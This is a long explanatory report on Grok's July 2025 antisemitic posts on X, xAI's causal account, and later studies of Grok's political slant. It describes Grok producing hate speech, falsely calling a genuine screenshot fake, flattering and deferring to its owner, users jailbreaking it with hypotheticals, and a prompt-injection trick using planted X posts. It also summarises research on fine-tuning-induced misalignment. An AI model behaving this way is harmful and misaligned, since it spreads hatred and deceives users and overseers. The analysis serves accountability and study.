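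Grok also posted abuse in Polish. It directed vulgar insults at Prime Minister Donald Tusk and called him a traitor who had sold Poland to Germany and the EU. Notes from Poland, a news site, pointed out that the main opposition party, Law and Justice, regularly accuses Tusk of serving German interests. But Grok also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from that party. Grok wrote one of the crudest posts, about a crisis in Tusk's marriage in the 1980s, in reply to a user who had asked for the story in the style of a gangster film.

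Quartz reported that in Turkey, Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Turkish authorities also complained of insults to religious values, according to Malay Mail (2025). A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

All of this came from the public @grok bot. Mowshowitz wrote that, by all reports at the time, the private Grok chat behaved normally.

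### How many replies were there?

Nobody has published a full count of Grok's offensive replies, and the partial counts vary in quality. The most reliable figures are X's own view counts. One of the posts about Tusk had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, and another had over 15,000. View counts measure how often X displayed a post, not how many people read it or how many offensive replies Grok wrote.

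Stancil counted hundreds of violent posts by the end of Tuesday and took screenshots before xAI deleted the worst ones. The count is his alone, but he was the target of the posts and was following the replies as they came in.

The most quoted number comes from a July 21 letter to Musk, in which U.S. Senate and House members (2025) from both parties wrote that Grok had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis "over 100 times in the span of an hour". They didn't identify the trope or who counted. They probably meant "every damn time". Anyone could have searched X for that phrase before the deletions, so the figure is plausible but hard to check now.

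Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, said that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new behavior. He still blamed the July prompt for turning Grok into "an antisemitism machine". A search for the phrase would also turn up harmless uses, since it is an ordinary English expression. The Daily Dot reported that after the Steinberg thread went viral, people began sharing strange replies from as far back as July 5. At least some of the strange replies therefore came before both the published edit and the code update, though the Nazi posts that made the news date from July 8.

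### The shutdown and the apology

xAI wrote that it had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8 and started to investigate at once, in a passage of its statement that Willison copied. By its own figures, it did not switch the update off until the middle of the afternoon. The table gives the known times.

| Pacific time | Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 7, about 11 PM | July 8, about 2 AM | xAI deploys the code update |
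| July 8, morning | July 8, morning or early afternoon | xAI notices bad replies |
| July 8, about 3 PM | July 8, about 6 PM | The 16 hours end; Grok disowns its praise of Hitler |
| July 8, about 4 PM | July 8, about 7 PM | The Grok account posts xAI's first statement |

At least three hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown, if "morning" means morning in California, where xAI has its offices. Grok kept answering in the meantime. Gizmodo (2025) reproduced a post, stamped 12:25 PM without a time zone, in which a far-right user asked for more examples like Steinberg. Grok replied with a list of Jewish academics.

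News reports say Grok's text replies stopped in the afternoon or in the evening, which fits a shutdown at about 3 PM in California (6 PM in New York). Grok could still reply with images for a while, but then those stopped too. At about the same time, Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", although xAI's later account does not mention a model change that day.

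xAI was already deleting posts by then. Its statement an hour later acknowledged the "inappropriate posts" and said that the company was removing them and had acted to block hate speech. Complaints had come from X users and from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism. The ADL had tested the bot itself and called its output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) carried the statement soon after 9 PM Eastern.

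On the same day, xAI removed the line allowing "politically incorrect" claims from the bot's published prompt for Grok 3, the model in use at the time. The Decoder found that the prompt for Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, contained the same permission.

Musk said on Wednesday, July 9, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That morning, X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned without saying whether her decision was related to the posts. xAI launched Grok 4 the same day, on a schedule set before the scandal. Grok 4 did not write the July 8 posts. Users soon tested the new model by asking which group was most responsible for mass migration to the West and requesting a one-word answer. Grok answered "Jews", according to Tufekci.

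xAI apologized late on Friday, July 11, more than three days after the first Nazi posts. In a thread on the Grok account, it wrote that it was sorry for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and described the code update for the first time. It said it had removed the old code and would publish the bot's new prompt. The fuller text in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) includes thanks to the X users who had reported the problem. The bot then resumed posting on X, where some users complained about the fix and asked for MechaHitler back.

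## What caused the July posts?

In its apology on the night of July 11, xAI wrote that the "root cause" of the posts was the update to the upstream code, and that this was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had added retired instructions to the text that Grok read.

The company listed about a dozen revived instructions. Several were harmless, such as rules against posting links or promising to do things for users. Others described Grok's character, for example that it should be "maximally based". Guive's *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* describes "based" as mostly a term of praise in right-wing internet culture. The list also included the "extremely skeptical" line that xAI had published in May.

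To find the harmful lines, xAI ran what it called "ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers take out one part of a system and run it again to see what changes. For a prompt, that usually means deleting one line at a time and replaying the same posts. xAI blamed three lines, which Willison copied from its statement:

- The offense line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
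- The tone line told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect that in its response.
- The engagement line told it to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information from the original post.

xAI also described three bad effects, but it tied only one of them to a particular line. It wrote that the tone line made Grok put matching the earlier posts in a thread ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. It blamed the lines jointly for the other two effects. Grok ignored its "core values" in order to be engaging, which could lead it to voice "unethical or controversial opinions", and it reinforced whatever leaning a user had already triggered, including hate speech. The engagement line is the obvious source of the wish to engage, and the offense line probably influenced which opinions came out, but xAI did not spell this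 out.

### How one thread could escalate

Suppose a town library paints its doors orange. Someone posts a photo on X and writes that a clown must have picked the color. Someone else replies that library people are all like that. Then a third user tags @grok and asks why the doors are orange.

The upstream code joins the system prompt, the two posts and the question into one text. Without the tone line, the insults are only background to the question, and Grok might answer that the library wanted the doors to match its new signs. The tone line turns the insults into a sample of how Grok should write, so it might answer that clowns love bright colors and that library people never learn. Under the engagement line, Grok also must not repeat what is already in the post. This adds to the problem, because Grok can't just agree that a clown picked the color and has to come up with something new.

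The third user asks, "Which library people?" The code assembles the text again, this time with Grok's own joke included, so the thread now contains three mocking posts instead of two. The model predicts what is likely to come next, so it will probably keep mocking, and it may now name a librarian. If someone objects, the objection is added too, but it is one polite post among several rude ones. In the same way, without the tone line, a sober first answer makes a sober second answer more likely.

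*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers gave models eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked about other topics, such as loneliness after a move abroad. In some runs they presented the examples only as documents to consult, and in others they also told the model to continue the examples' style, attitude and decision rule. As a control, they repeated both versions with sensible advice of about the same length. Another model scored each answer, and people checked a sample of the scores.

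The table gives the share of misaligned answers, meaning coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the questions were unrelated to money or physical risk.

| Examples in the text | Documents to consult | Told to continue their style |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless advice on money | 0% | 54.3% |
| Reckless advice on sports | 1.4% | 54.3% |
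| Sensible advice on either | 0% | 0% |

In the experiment, the bad examples and the instruction to copy them each had almost no effect alone. Together they changed more than half of the answers, including answers on subjects that weren't in the examples. This supports xAI's claim that a short line about tone could have a large effect in a hateful thread. However, the experiment used a more forceful instruction than xAI's tone line, and it involved reckless advice rather than Nazi propaganda.

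Liu and colleagues also tested Grok 4.1, a later model than the one behind the July posts. When the reckless financial advice appeared as Grok's own earlier answers and the researchers told it to continue, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same advice appeared as the output of a tool, fewer than 2% were. If the July bot worked in a similar way, its own earlier replies in a thread would have influenced it much more than anything it found in a search. But nobody outside xAI knows whether the upstream code marked those replies as Grok's own or mixed them in with everyone else's.

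A model that copies a tone can also exaggerate it. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote posts in the character of social media users, with 30 comments in the prompt. Posts from Google's models often ranked at the very top of the toxicity range of those comments, while posts from Mistral's models mostly fell near the middle. If a model exaggerates toxicity, each reply could make a thread slightly worse for the next reply to copy.

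### The antisemitism that nobody had asked for

xAI's account works best for threads in which users were already posting hate. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had brought up antisemitism by itself in one of the most widely shared examples, and the Steinberg thread shows the problem. The fake account's post was hateful, but its target was white children, and it did not mention Jews. Grok added the remark about the surname. If Grok had only been copying the thread, its reply should have been angry, but there was nothing antisemitic in the post to copy.

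Users' corrections of Grok strengthen the objection. If Grok had been reflecting the tone of the thread, these corrections should have moderated its replies, but they did so only briefly. Grok admitted its mistake and then continued making antisemitic comments.

One reply to Johnston is that Grok was copying posts from outside the thread. CBS News reported that several users thought the bot was drawing on far-right troll accounts. Strangers' posts could already steer Grok's answers months before July. In February 2025, Willison noted in *14 posts tagged "grok"* that Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts as part of every response. He described a trick by Fabian Stelzer, who had posted hidden instructions on X next to a made-up word. Anyone who then used that word in a question to Grok got a haiku about an AI product. Willison called X one of the most hostile environments he could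 imagine for this kind of attack.

xAI's statement is ambiguous on this point. It wrote that the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", which could include posts that Grok found by searching. But when it described the effects in detail, it mentioned only hate speech "in the same X thread".

The other possibility is that the revived instructions gave Grok a character, as well as telling it to copy a thread's tone. A bot that is "maximally based" and unafraid to offend might produce a far-right meme about a Jewish surname even if nobody in the thread had used one. That would answer Johnston's objection and still leave the code update as the cause, but it would also mean that xAI put too much weight on the tone instruction. The control in the experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests this, since the instruction to copy did no harm when there was nothing harmful to copy.

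### Was it the published line?

Before xAI gave its explanation, many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line that it had added to the published prompt on July 6. Willison made the same guess on July 10, and also suspected the instruction to treat the media's subjective viewpoints as biased. Two days later he added a correction, because xAI had blamed sentences that were not in its published prompts. His guess was still close, because the published line and the offense line are similar instructions, except that the published one required claims to be "well substantiated".

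The best evidence against the published line as the cause is the timing of Grok's change in tone. *MechaHitler*, a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares Grok's replies to Polish users on two consecutive days. On Monday, July 7, Grok stated facts neutrally and did not respond in kind to provocative language. On Tuesday morning, it was swearing about a Polish politician. The code update went live at about 8 AM on Tuesday in Poland, which fits xAI's explanation. If xAI activated the published line when it uploaded the file, the line should already have been in use on Monday. But the video gives only a few examples, which 80,000 Hours chose.

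Some of the strange behavior came too early for either change to have caused it. Grok's comments about Jewish studio executives date from July 5. Gizmodo also described a reply from that weekend in which Grok answered a question about Musk and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. When users asked about the reply, Grok told them that the screenshot was fake. Something was wrong with the bot before Monday night, although it was not yet praising Hitler.

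Grok 4 provides some evidence that the published line mattered. Its prompt contained the same permission, and xAI wrote that the update had affected only the bot on X. Yet Grok 4 still answered "Jews" to the question about mass migration. This single answer can't prove much, because Grok 4 was a different model and the demand for one word pushed it to name someone. But it suggests that Grok could produce antisemitism without the revived instructions.

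The July 6 edit apparently removed lines about being cautious with material from X, and that removal may have done more harm than anything the edit added. Liu and colleagues tested a similar warning, a system message that told the model to treat the reckless examples as untrusted evidence. In four tests, the share of misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to zero out of 105. If the missing lines had a comparable effect on Grok, the edit removed a protection about a day before the code update made it necessary. xAI did not mention this possibility.

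### Did users manipulate Grok?

On July 9, Musk blamed Grok's eagerness to please. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that he later posted on X that there had been "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok". A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, so this second explanation is close to the one xAI gave at the end of the week. xAI also said it switched off the bot on Tuesday afternoon because of "increased abusive usage".

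Some users did try to provoke Grok. 80,000 Hours found that the account that first called Grok MechaHitler had posted for years about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had goaded into racism in 2016. The account's owner had promised to keep breaking things "until we get her back". When Grok refused to write violent posts about Stancil, other users got it to comply by phrasing the request as a hypothetical.

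This explains many individual posts, but not why they appeared on that Tuesday. Anyone on X had been able to tag the bot since early March, and trolls had presumably been trying to corrupt it all along, so something must have made it easier. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, spoke to Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* before xAI had given its account. He thought Musk had a point about manipulation, but that it did not "fully explain" the pro-Nazi replies.

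Users may also have influenced Grok indirectly, by choosing which replies to share. 80,000 Hours noticed that Grok was inconsistent early in the day, praising Hitler when someone baited it and then calling him a genocidal monster in a follow-up. People shared the praise and ignored the condemnation. If Grok then searched X for context, it would have found mostly its own worst replies, which could have made the next ones worse. xAI later admitted that Grok 4 had picked up the MechaHitler meme in a search, so this kind of loop can happen, though nobody has shown that it did on July 8.

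Musk's description of Grok as too eager to please also fits later research. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested AI systems with scripted users who differed only in political identity. Each user revealed that identity in small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The paper reports that Grok adapted its answers even on contentious subjects, such as gun control, on which the user had not expressed a view. It also reports that the systems' behavior changed between versions, so these results may not apply to the Grok of July 2025.

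### Was the model itself at fault?

The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that any prompt could fully explain the posts. In a comment that Willison added to his post, Bicking wrote that other models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism, and ideating rape" by a small change to the system prompt. He argued that even if the prompt did set off Grok's behavior, this would show that xAI was much less careful about safety than other companies.

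Musk made a similar point on July 12, hours after xAI had called the cause "independent" of the model. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was trying to avoid both MechaHitler and a Grok that was too left-wing for him, and he expected the next foundation model to be much better. Maginative reproduced the posts.

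The two statements conflict less than they seem to. xAI was explaining what changed on July 7, and the evidence supports its account. It wrote that no other service using its models was affected, and users at the time found that the private Grok chat behaved normally. If xAI had switched to worse weights, the problem should have appeared there too, unless the bot ran on its own weights. Musk was explaining why a better prompt could not easily solve the problem. Both explanations can be true, because the same weights can be harmless under one prompt and dangerous under another. But xAI's wording suggested that the model needed no repair, and Musk clearly thought it did.

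Some people suspected that the model itself had changed. Ringer thought the posts probably came from a "soft launch" of Grok 4, meaning that xAI had put the new model on X a few days before announcing it. 80,000 Hours called the evidence for such a launch "decent" but did not present it. The published prompt that xAI corrected on July 8 was for Grok 3, which counts against the idea, as does xAI's own account.

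*Elon Boasts of Grok's Incredible Cognitive Power*, by Tangermann, summarizes another explanation, which a person who had worked closely with Grok models gave to The Information. This person thought that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X seemed to lack some basic controls that companies usually add after pretraining. That would put the fault in fine-tuning or filtering, while Musk blamed the raw text used to train the model. Messing also expected protection against hate speech to come from fine-tuning or an output filter, and said that relying on a line in the prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

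#### Can a short instruction turn other models?

Bicking's claim about other models is partly right. *Political Plasticity* (2026) reports how models answered political questions when the system prompt gave them a role with a "Left" or "Right" ideology. Most of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers, but some, including the small GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, shifted markedly on both economic and personal freedom. In the experiment with reckless advice, Liu and colleagues found no effect on GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a strong effect on Gemini, and a weaker one on Grok 4.1. Other models can therefore also change character in response to their input, but a company can evidently build a model that resists such changes.

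Guive tested the July instructions more directly by giving several of the revived lines to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, along with sample conversations based on replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts". He called the assistant "Grak" to avoid using Grok's name. The model reproduced Grok's answers about Hitler, Steinberg and Stancil. After a reader pointed out that "Grak" was obviously similar to "Grok", he changed the name to "Elvira" and got the same behavior, though it took more tries.

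The experiment shows that the revived lines and a few nasty sample conversations are enough to produce MechaHitler in a model without safety training, but not that the lines are enough by themselves. Guive said in the comments that the conversations stood in for fine-tuning, because he thought xAI had probably trained Grok on the replies to Musk's post or on something like them. Another commenter recalled that the system prompt alone had not reproduced the result. Guive did not report how often the model gave each kind of answer.

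He argues that a model fills in a vague character with a stereotype. If a prompt describes the assistant only as based, skeptical and happy to offend, the nearest match in the training text may be an extreme right-wing internet troll. Musk offered a cruder explanation of the same problem on July 13, complaining that the internet has plenty of left-wing and some right-wing nonsense but "not much in the middle".

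#### Could new training data have done it?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can change its character in surprising ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The examples had nothing to do with politics. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions, up from 0%. Some praised Nazi ideology, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

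Betley and colleagues then repeated the training with the same flawed code, but in each example the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered, not just their content. A model that learns to secretly insert flaws into people's code seems to take on the character of someone who would do that, including the other views such a person might hold.

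If xAI did fine-tune Grok on the "divisive facts" that users sent in, the training could have produced a similar shift. That would help explain the odd replies of July 5, the day after Musk announced that Grok had improved. Messing also thought a change in training was a more likely cause than one line in the prompt. But training can't easily explain why Grok's behavior got so much worse on Tuesday morning, or why the private chat stayed normal. At most, it may have made Grok's behavior easier to change.

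### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations can be true together. The code update best explains why the replies became so much worse on July 8. The model's training and the lack of an effective filter would explain why a few lines about tone and offense led to praise of Hitler instead of ordinary rudeness. Users then looked for the worst replies the weakened bot would give, and the Sunday edit may have weakened it further. Czopek, writing before xAI had explained anything, also thought that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathered had all likely played a role.

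A few of the explanations contradict each other. Grok can't have been only repeating the hate in existing threads if it introduced antisemitism into one that had none. If Grok 4 was already running on X, xAI's statement about the model was wrong. If the problem lay in the pretraining data, as Musk believed, deleting the old instructions removed the trigger but not the underlying weakness.

xAI could have settled much of this by publishing the results of its ablations. It named the three lines but gave no numbers, so outsiders don't know how many threads it replayed, how often Grok produced hateful replies with all the instructions in place, or how far that rate fell when a given line was missing. The numbers matter because Grok's answers varied so much. A bot that praises Hitler in one reply and condemns him in the next can seem cured after a handful of tests.

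Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If the offense line and the "maximally based" line were each enough to make Grok behave like a troll, deleting only one would not stop the behavior. Engineers would miss both causes unless they deleted the two lines together. xAI did not say whether it tested combinations, or whether the "politically incorrect" line was in the prompt during the tests. Outsiders can't repeat the work properly because they lack the upstream code and many of the threads that xAI deleted.

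xAI did not say what the update was for, why the retired instructions were still in the code, or how they became active again. It wrote only that the change had "triggered an unintended action". 80,000 Hours attributes the mistake to an "unnamed engineer", but xAI's statement does not mention any individual. xAI also did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update. The stricter review it had promised in May was for prompt changes, and an update to upstream code might not have counted as one, even though it changed Grok's instructions.

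## How far did approved changes shift Grok's answers?

xAI disowned the May edit and apologized for the July code update, but in the same months it also changed Grok in ways that it stood by. Employees made these approved changes with the same tool as the May edit, a few lines of text in the system prompt. The main difference was that the company's leadership wanted them.

The New York Times measured the effect of approved changes on Grok's answers in September 2025. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, Stuart Thompson and three colleagues used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. They re-created older versions of the chatbot by attaching system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

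By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData, a data visualization blog. There were 41 questions, so at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. The rightward shifts were mostly on government and the economy, and the leftward shifts were mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These counts don't show how far each answer moved, so they can't be used to calculate an average shift.

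Grok's drift to the right was uneven. Just after the Nazi posts, an update moved its answers clearly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, as heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports. The table combines the changes to the prompt with sample answers that The Decoder took from the Times.

| Date in 2025 | xAI's prompt | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
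| May 16 | The prompt in use after the South Africa episode | Grok can't judge whether the left or the right has been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| July 6 | xAI allows "politically incorrect" claims | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| July 8 | xAI removes that permission | The number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
| July 11 | xAI tells Grok not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media | There are two genders, and the other view is "subjective fluff" |
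| July 15 | xAI restores the permission | None reported |

The quoted July 6 answer about violence mentions only the number of incidents, not deaths, but The Decoder noted that multiple studies support the claim that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly".

### What the re-created versions can show

If the reporters used the same model throughout, as The Decoder's description suggests, the differences between dates must come from the prompt, apart from random variation. The Times also tested a business version that runs without these editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, resembling those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that a few sentences of instruction caused much of the slant on X.

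But the test did not record what the bot posted on X. It left out the threads, the search results of the day and any output filters. It also relied on prompts that xAI had made public, so it could not capture the 16 hours in July when upstream code added other instructions. Under the May prompt, the re-created Grok avoided the question about violence, while the live bot had told a user in June that the right was more violent. Either xAI had changed the prompt in between, or something outside the prompt affected the answer.

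Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* separately tested the finished chatbot. It compared seven chatbots' results on two political quizzes with those of a 2024 study. On the 62-statement Political Compass Test, Grok had moved noticeably to the right, while the other mainstream chatbots had barely moved. However, a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz classified the same Grok as an "establishment liberal". The results are therefore better evidence of the direction Grok moved than of its position on any scale.

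### The greatest threat to Western civilization

On July 10, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Latin Times' *Musk Rails Against Own Idiotic AI Chatbot Model Declaring Misinformation Biggest Threat* quotes a longer version of the answer, which names "societal polarization" fueled by misinformation and disinformation. Most reports shorten this to misinformation and disinformation. The remedies Grok proposed included regulating social media and AI platforms, and Musk owned both kinds of platform.

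Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised, "Will fix in the morning." The next day, Grok answered the same question with "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning birth rates too low to keep the population from shrinking. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) noted that Musk often raises this subject.

Brookings attributes Grok's shift mostly to fine-tuning and uses this example to illustrate it, but one night is very little time for fine-tuning. The prompt is a likelier cause, since xAI changed it on the day the new answer appeared. However, the known lines from that day tell Grok to be more independent and to distrust the media, and do not mention births. A general push away from mainstream sources may have been enough to change the answer, or xAI may have made another change that it did not publish. Grok may also have found Musk's own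 posts, since it was searching for them that week.

Musk promised the correction publicly, so it was clearly authorized. It is unknown whether anyone reviewed it, and the next-morning deadline left little time for testing.

### The line comes back

On July 15, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's summary of the Times analysis. xAI had removed that permission a week earlier, on the day of the Nazi posts.

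The return of the line fits xAI's account of what happened in July. If xAI believed its own tests, it would have concluded that the upstream code had caused the posts and that the published line was safe to use. But the published line is close in meaning to the offense line, which xAI had just blamed. xAI knew by then what the bot could produce, and the company, not an employee acting alone, decided to restore the line anyway.

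### A habit that nobody wrote down

Soon after xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a contested question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports reproducing this on his first attempt, when he asked for a one-word answer to "who do you support" in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In one step it searched for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and in another it wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

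The Decoder reported similar searches on abortion and the First Amendment, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango. The news agency AFP found in its own tests, published by SpaceDaily, that Grok referred to Musk on only some questions. On the New York mayoral election, Grok studied the polls and then checked Musk's posts, which did not mention the race. It then guessed that the plans of the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, "could conflict with Elon's vision".

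Grok's searches for Musk's views may not have come from a hidden instruction. When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions to its search tool, neither text mentioned Musk. A model can invent such texts, as the May episode showed, but xAI's explanation did not involve an instruction either. The company wrote on July 15 that the model "reasons that as an AI it doesn't have an opinion" and, knowing that xAI built it, searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order "to align itself with the company". eWeek reported that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts, but it is a weak source on this point because the same article said the July posts were blamed on a rogue employee, which was not xAI's explanation.

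Willison found a small piece of evidence for xAI's version. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. The word "you" seems to have prompted Grok to search for its owner's opinion because it had none of its own. Grok could have deferred to Musk without anyone asking it to, since its prompt identified it as xAI's product, its training text presumably contained plenty about who owns xAI, and it had a search tool.

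Training may have contributed more directly. If the people who rated Grok's answers preferred ones that Musk would like, the model could have learned to seek out his views. Outsiders had little information about this because xAI had launched Grok 4 without the usual technical description, as Fast Company Middle East noted.

xAI treated the searches as a fault and changed the prompt to discourage them. The episode is neither an unauthorized change nor an approved one, since apparently nobody had decided that Grok should consult Musk. Code review could not have caught it, because there was no line of text for a reviewer to reject.

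### The praise of November 2025

In November 2025, users on X reported for about a week that Grok kept ranking Musk above everyone else. It called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Leonardo da Vinci, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025). 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* lists Grok's claims that Musk was a better role model than Jesus and that a football team should have drafted him before the star quarterback Peyton Manning. Many of the posts then disappeared.

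Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* reproduces a November 20 post in which Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model produces something its makers tried to prevent. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) reported that some users baited Grok with increasingly absurd comparisons. But The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* found that many prompts were open-ended, and Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that Musk never explained how such simple questions could be adversarial.

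Baiting explains why the categories were so strange, but not why Grok kept picking Musk as the winner, even on ordinary questions about sport or intelligence. Something must have made Grok favor its owner before the baiting began.

404 Media wrote that somebody had "seemingly" reprogrammed the bot, though no instruction to praise Musk has come to light. The new model, Grok 4.1, is another possible cause. Know Your Meme's references include a report that it was more sycophantic than its predecessor. But sycophancy normally means telling users what they want to hear, and many of these users were making fun of Musk. Asking the same questions about another billionaire at the time, in fresh conversations, would have shown whether Grok's answers were flattering in general or favored Musk specifically, but not whether anyone had ordered the favoritism.

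### Measurements from 2026

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Still, 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

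The Post used the API with its own short system prompt, so the test measured Grok without the instructions xAI gives the bot on X. The Times had found a similar result a year earlier, when Grok without its editorial prompt was close to its rivals.

Trans rights were an exception. Grok took only the right-leaning position, which is also Musk's, and The Decoder suspected a deliberate intervention. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six models before Sweden's 2026 election, found something similar. On a scale that runs to +2 for full support, Grok scored +1.92 for repealing the country's gender recognition law, while the other models averaged +0.79. On adding a third legal gender, Grok scored -0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. No instruction in the prompt the Post supplied caused the slant in its test, so the slant must have come from Grok's training or from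 hidden text that xAI adds.

In October 2026, the firm Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell, published a study of nearly 500 American election races. When forced to choose a candidate through the API, Grok picked Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT picked Democrats in 97%, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The researchers noticed that some requests to Grok included extra instructions that they could not read, as Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Grok's answers through the API may therefore reflect hidden instructions as well as the model itself.

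Grok's choice of candidates also depended heavily on search. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 races. When it could search, it often cited conservative sources, so the material it retrieved may explain much of the 92%. Searching X can also shift answers to the left. Miyazaki and Hall gave AI models invented voter profiles and asked them to recommend a party in a Japanese election. The models made more left-leaning recommendations when a search of X was added, according to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, APARC.

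*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Grok's average position stayed about the same, so a single bias score would not have shown this change. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which tested Grok 4.3 while it was the model answering on X, argues that how researchers construct their questions can distort the political stance they measure.

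### May an owner choose a chatbot's politics?

An owner may generally give a product a political character, much as a newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line. The right-wing social network Gab advertises its chatbot Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Similarly, an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence", and a customer who chooses Grok for that reason has little reason to complain if it leans right. Neutrality is also hard to define. Many scholars Schaul describes think a middle position is still a position, and ChatGPT's answers in the Post's test were more one-sided than Grok's.

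But Musk has also described Grok as committed to "political neutrality" and as "maximally truth-seeking". *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints a version of Grok 4's prompt that mentions a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". A user who believes these descriptions may think an answer is impartial when xAI has adjusted it to suit Musk. In the study from which the Post took its questions, 10,000 Americans rated AI answers and preferred neutral ones even to those that matched their own party's views.

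The comparison with a newspaper is also weaker on X. Readers of a partisan paper usually chose it, while many people see an @grok reply only because someone else tagged the bot in a thread. The published prompts help, but few of those readers will look them up on GitHub, and the prompts don't cover training or hidden text. Ceren Budak, who studies social media and politics at the University of Michigan, told the Post that companies should make their "current value systems" clear to users. xAI could do that without making Grok less conservative.

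Approval also does not make a change easier to notice. Users caught the May edit within hours because Grok kept bringing up South Africa in replies about baseball and dogs. The approved edits mostly changed the answers to questions people asked about politics, and someone who saw only the new answer had nothing to compare it with.

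## Did xAI's remedies work?

xAI's statement of May 15, 2025, which IT-Online quoted at length, contained three promises:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".
- It would add checks so that its employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would staff a monitoring team around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

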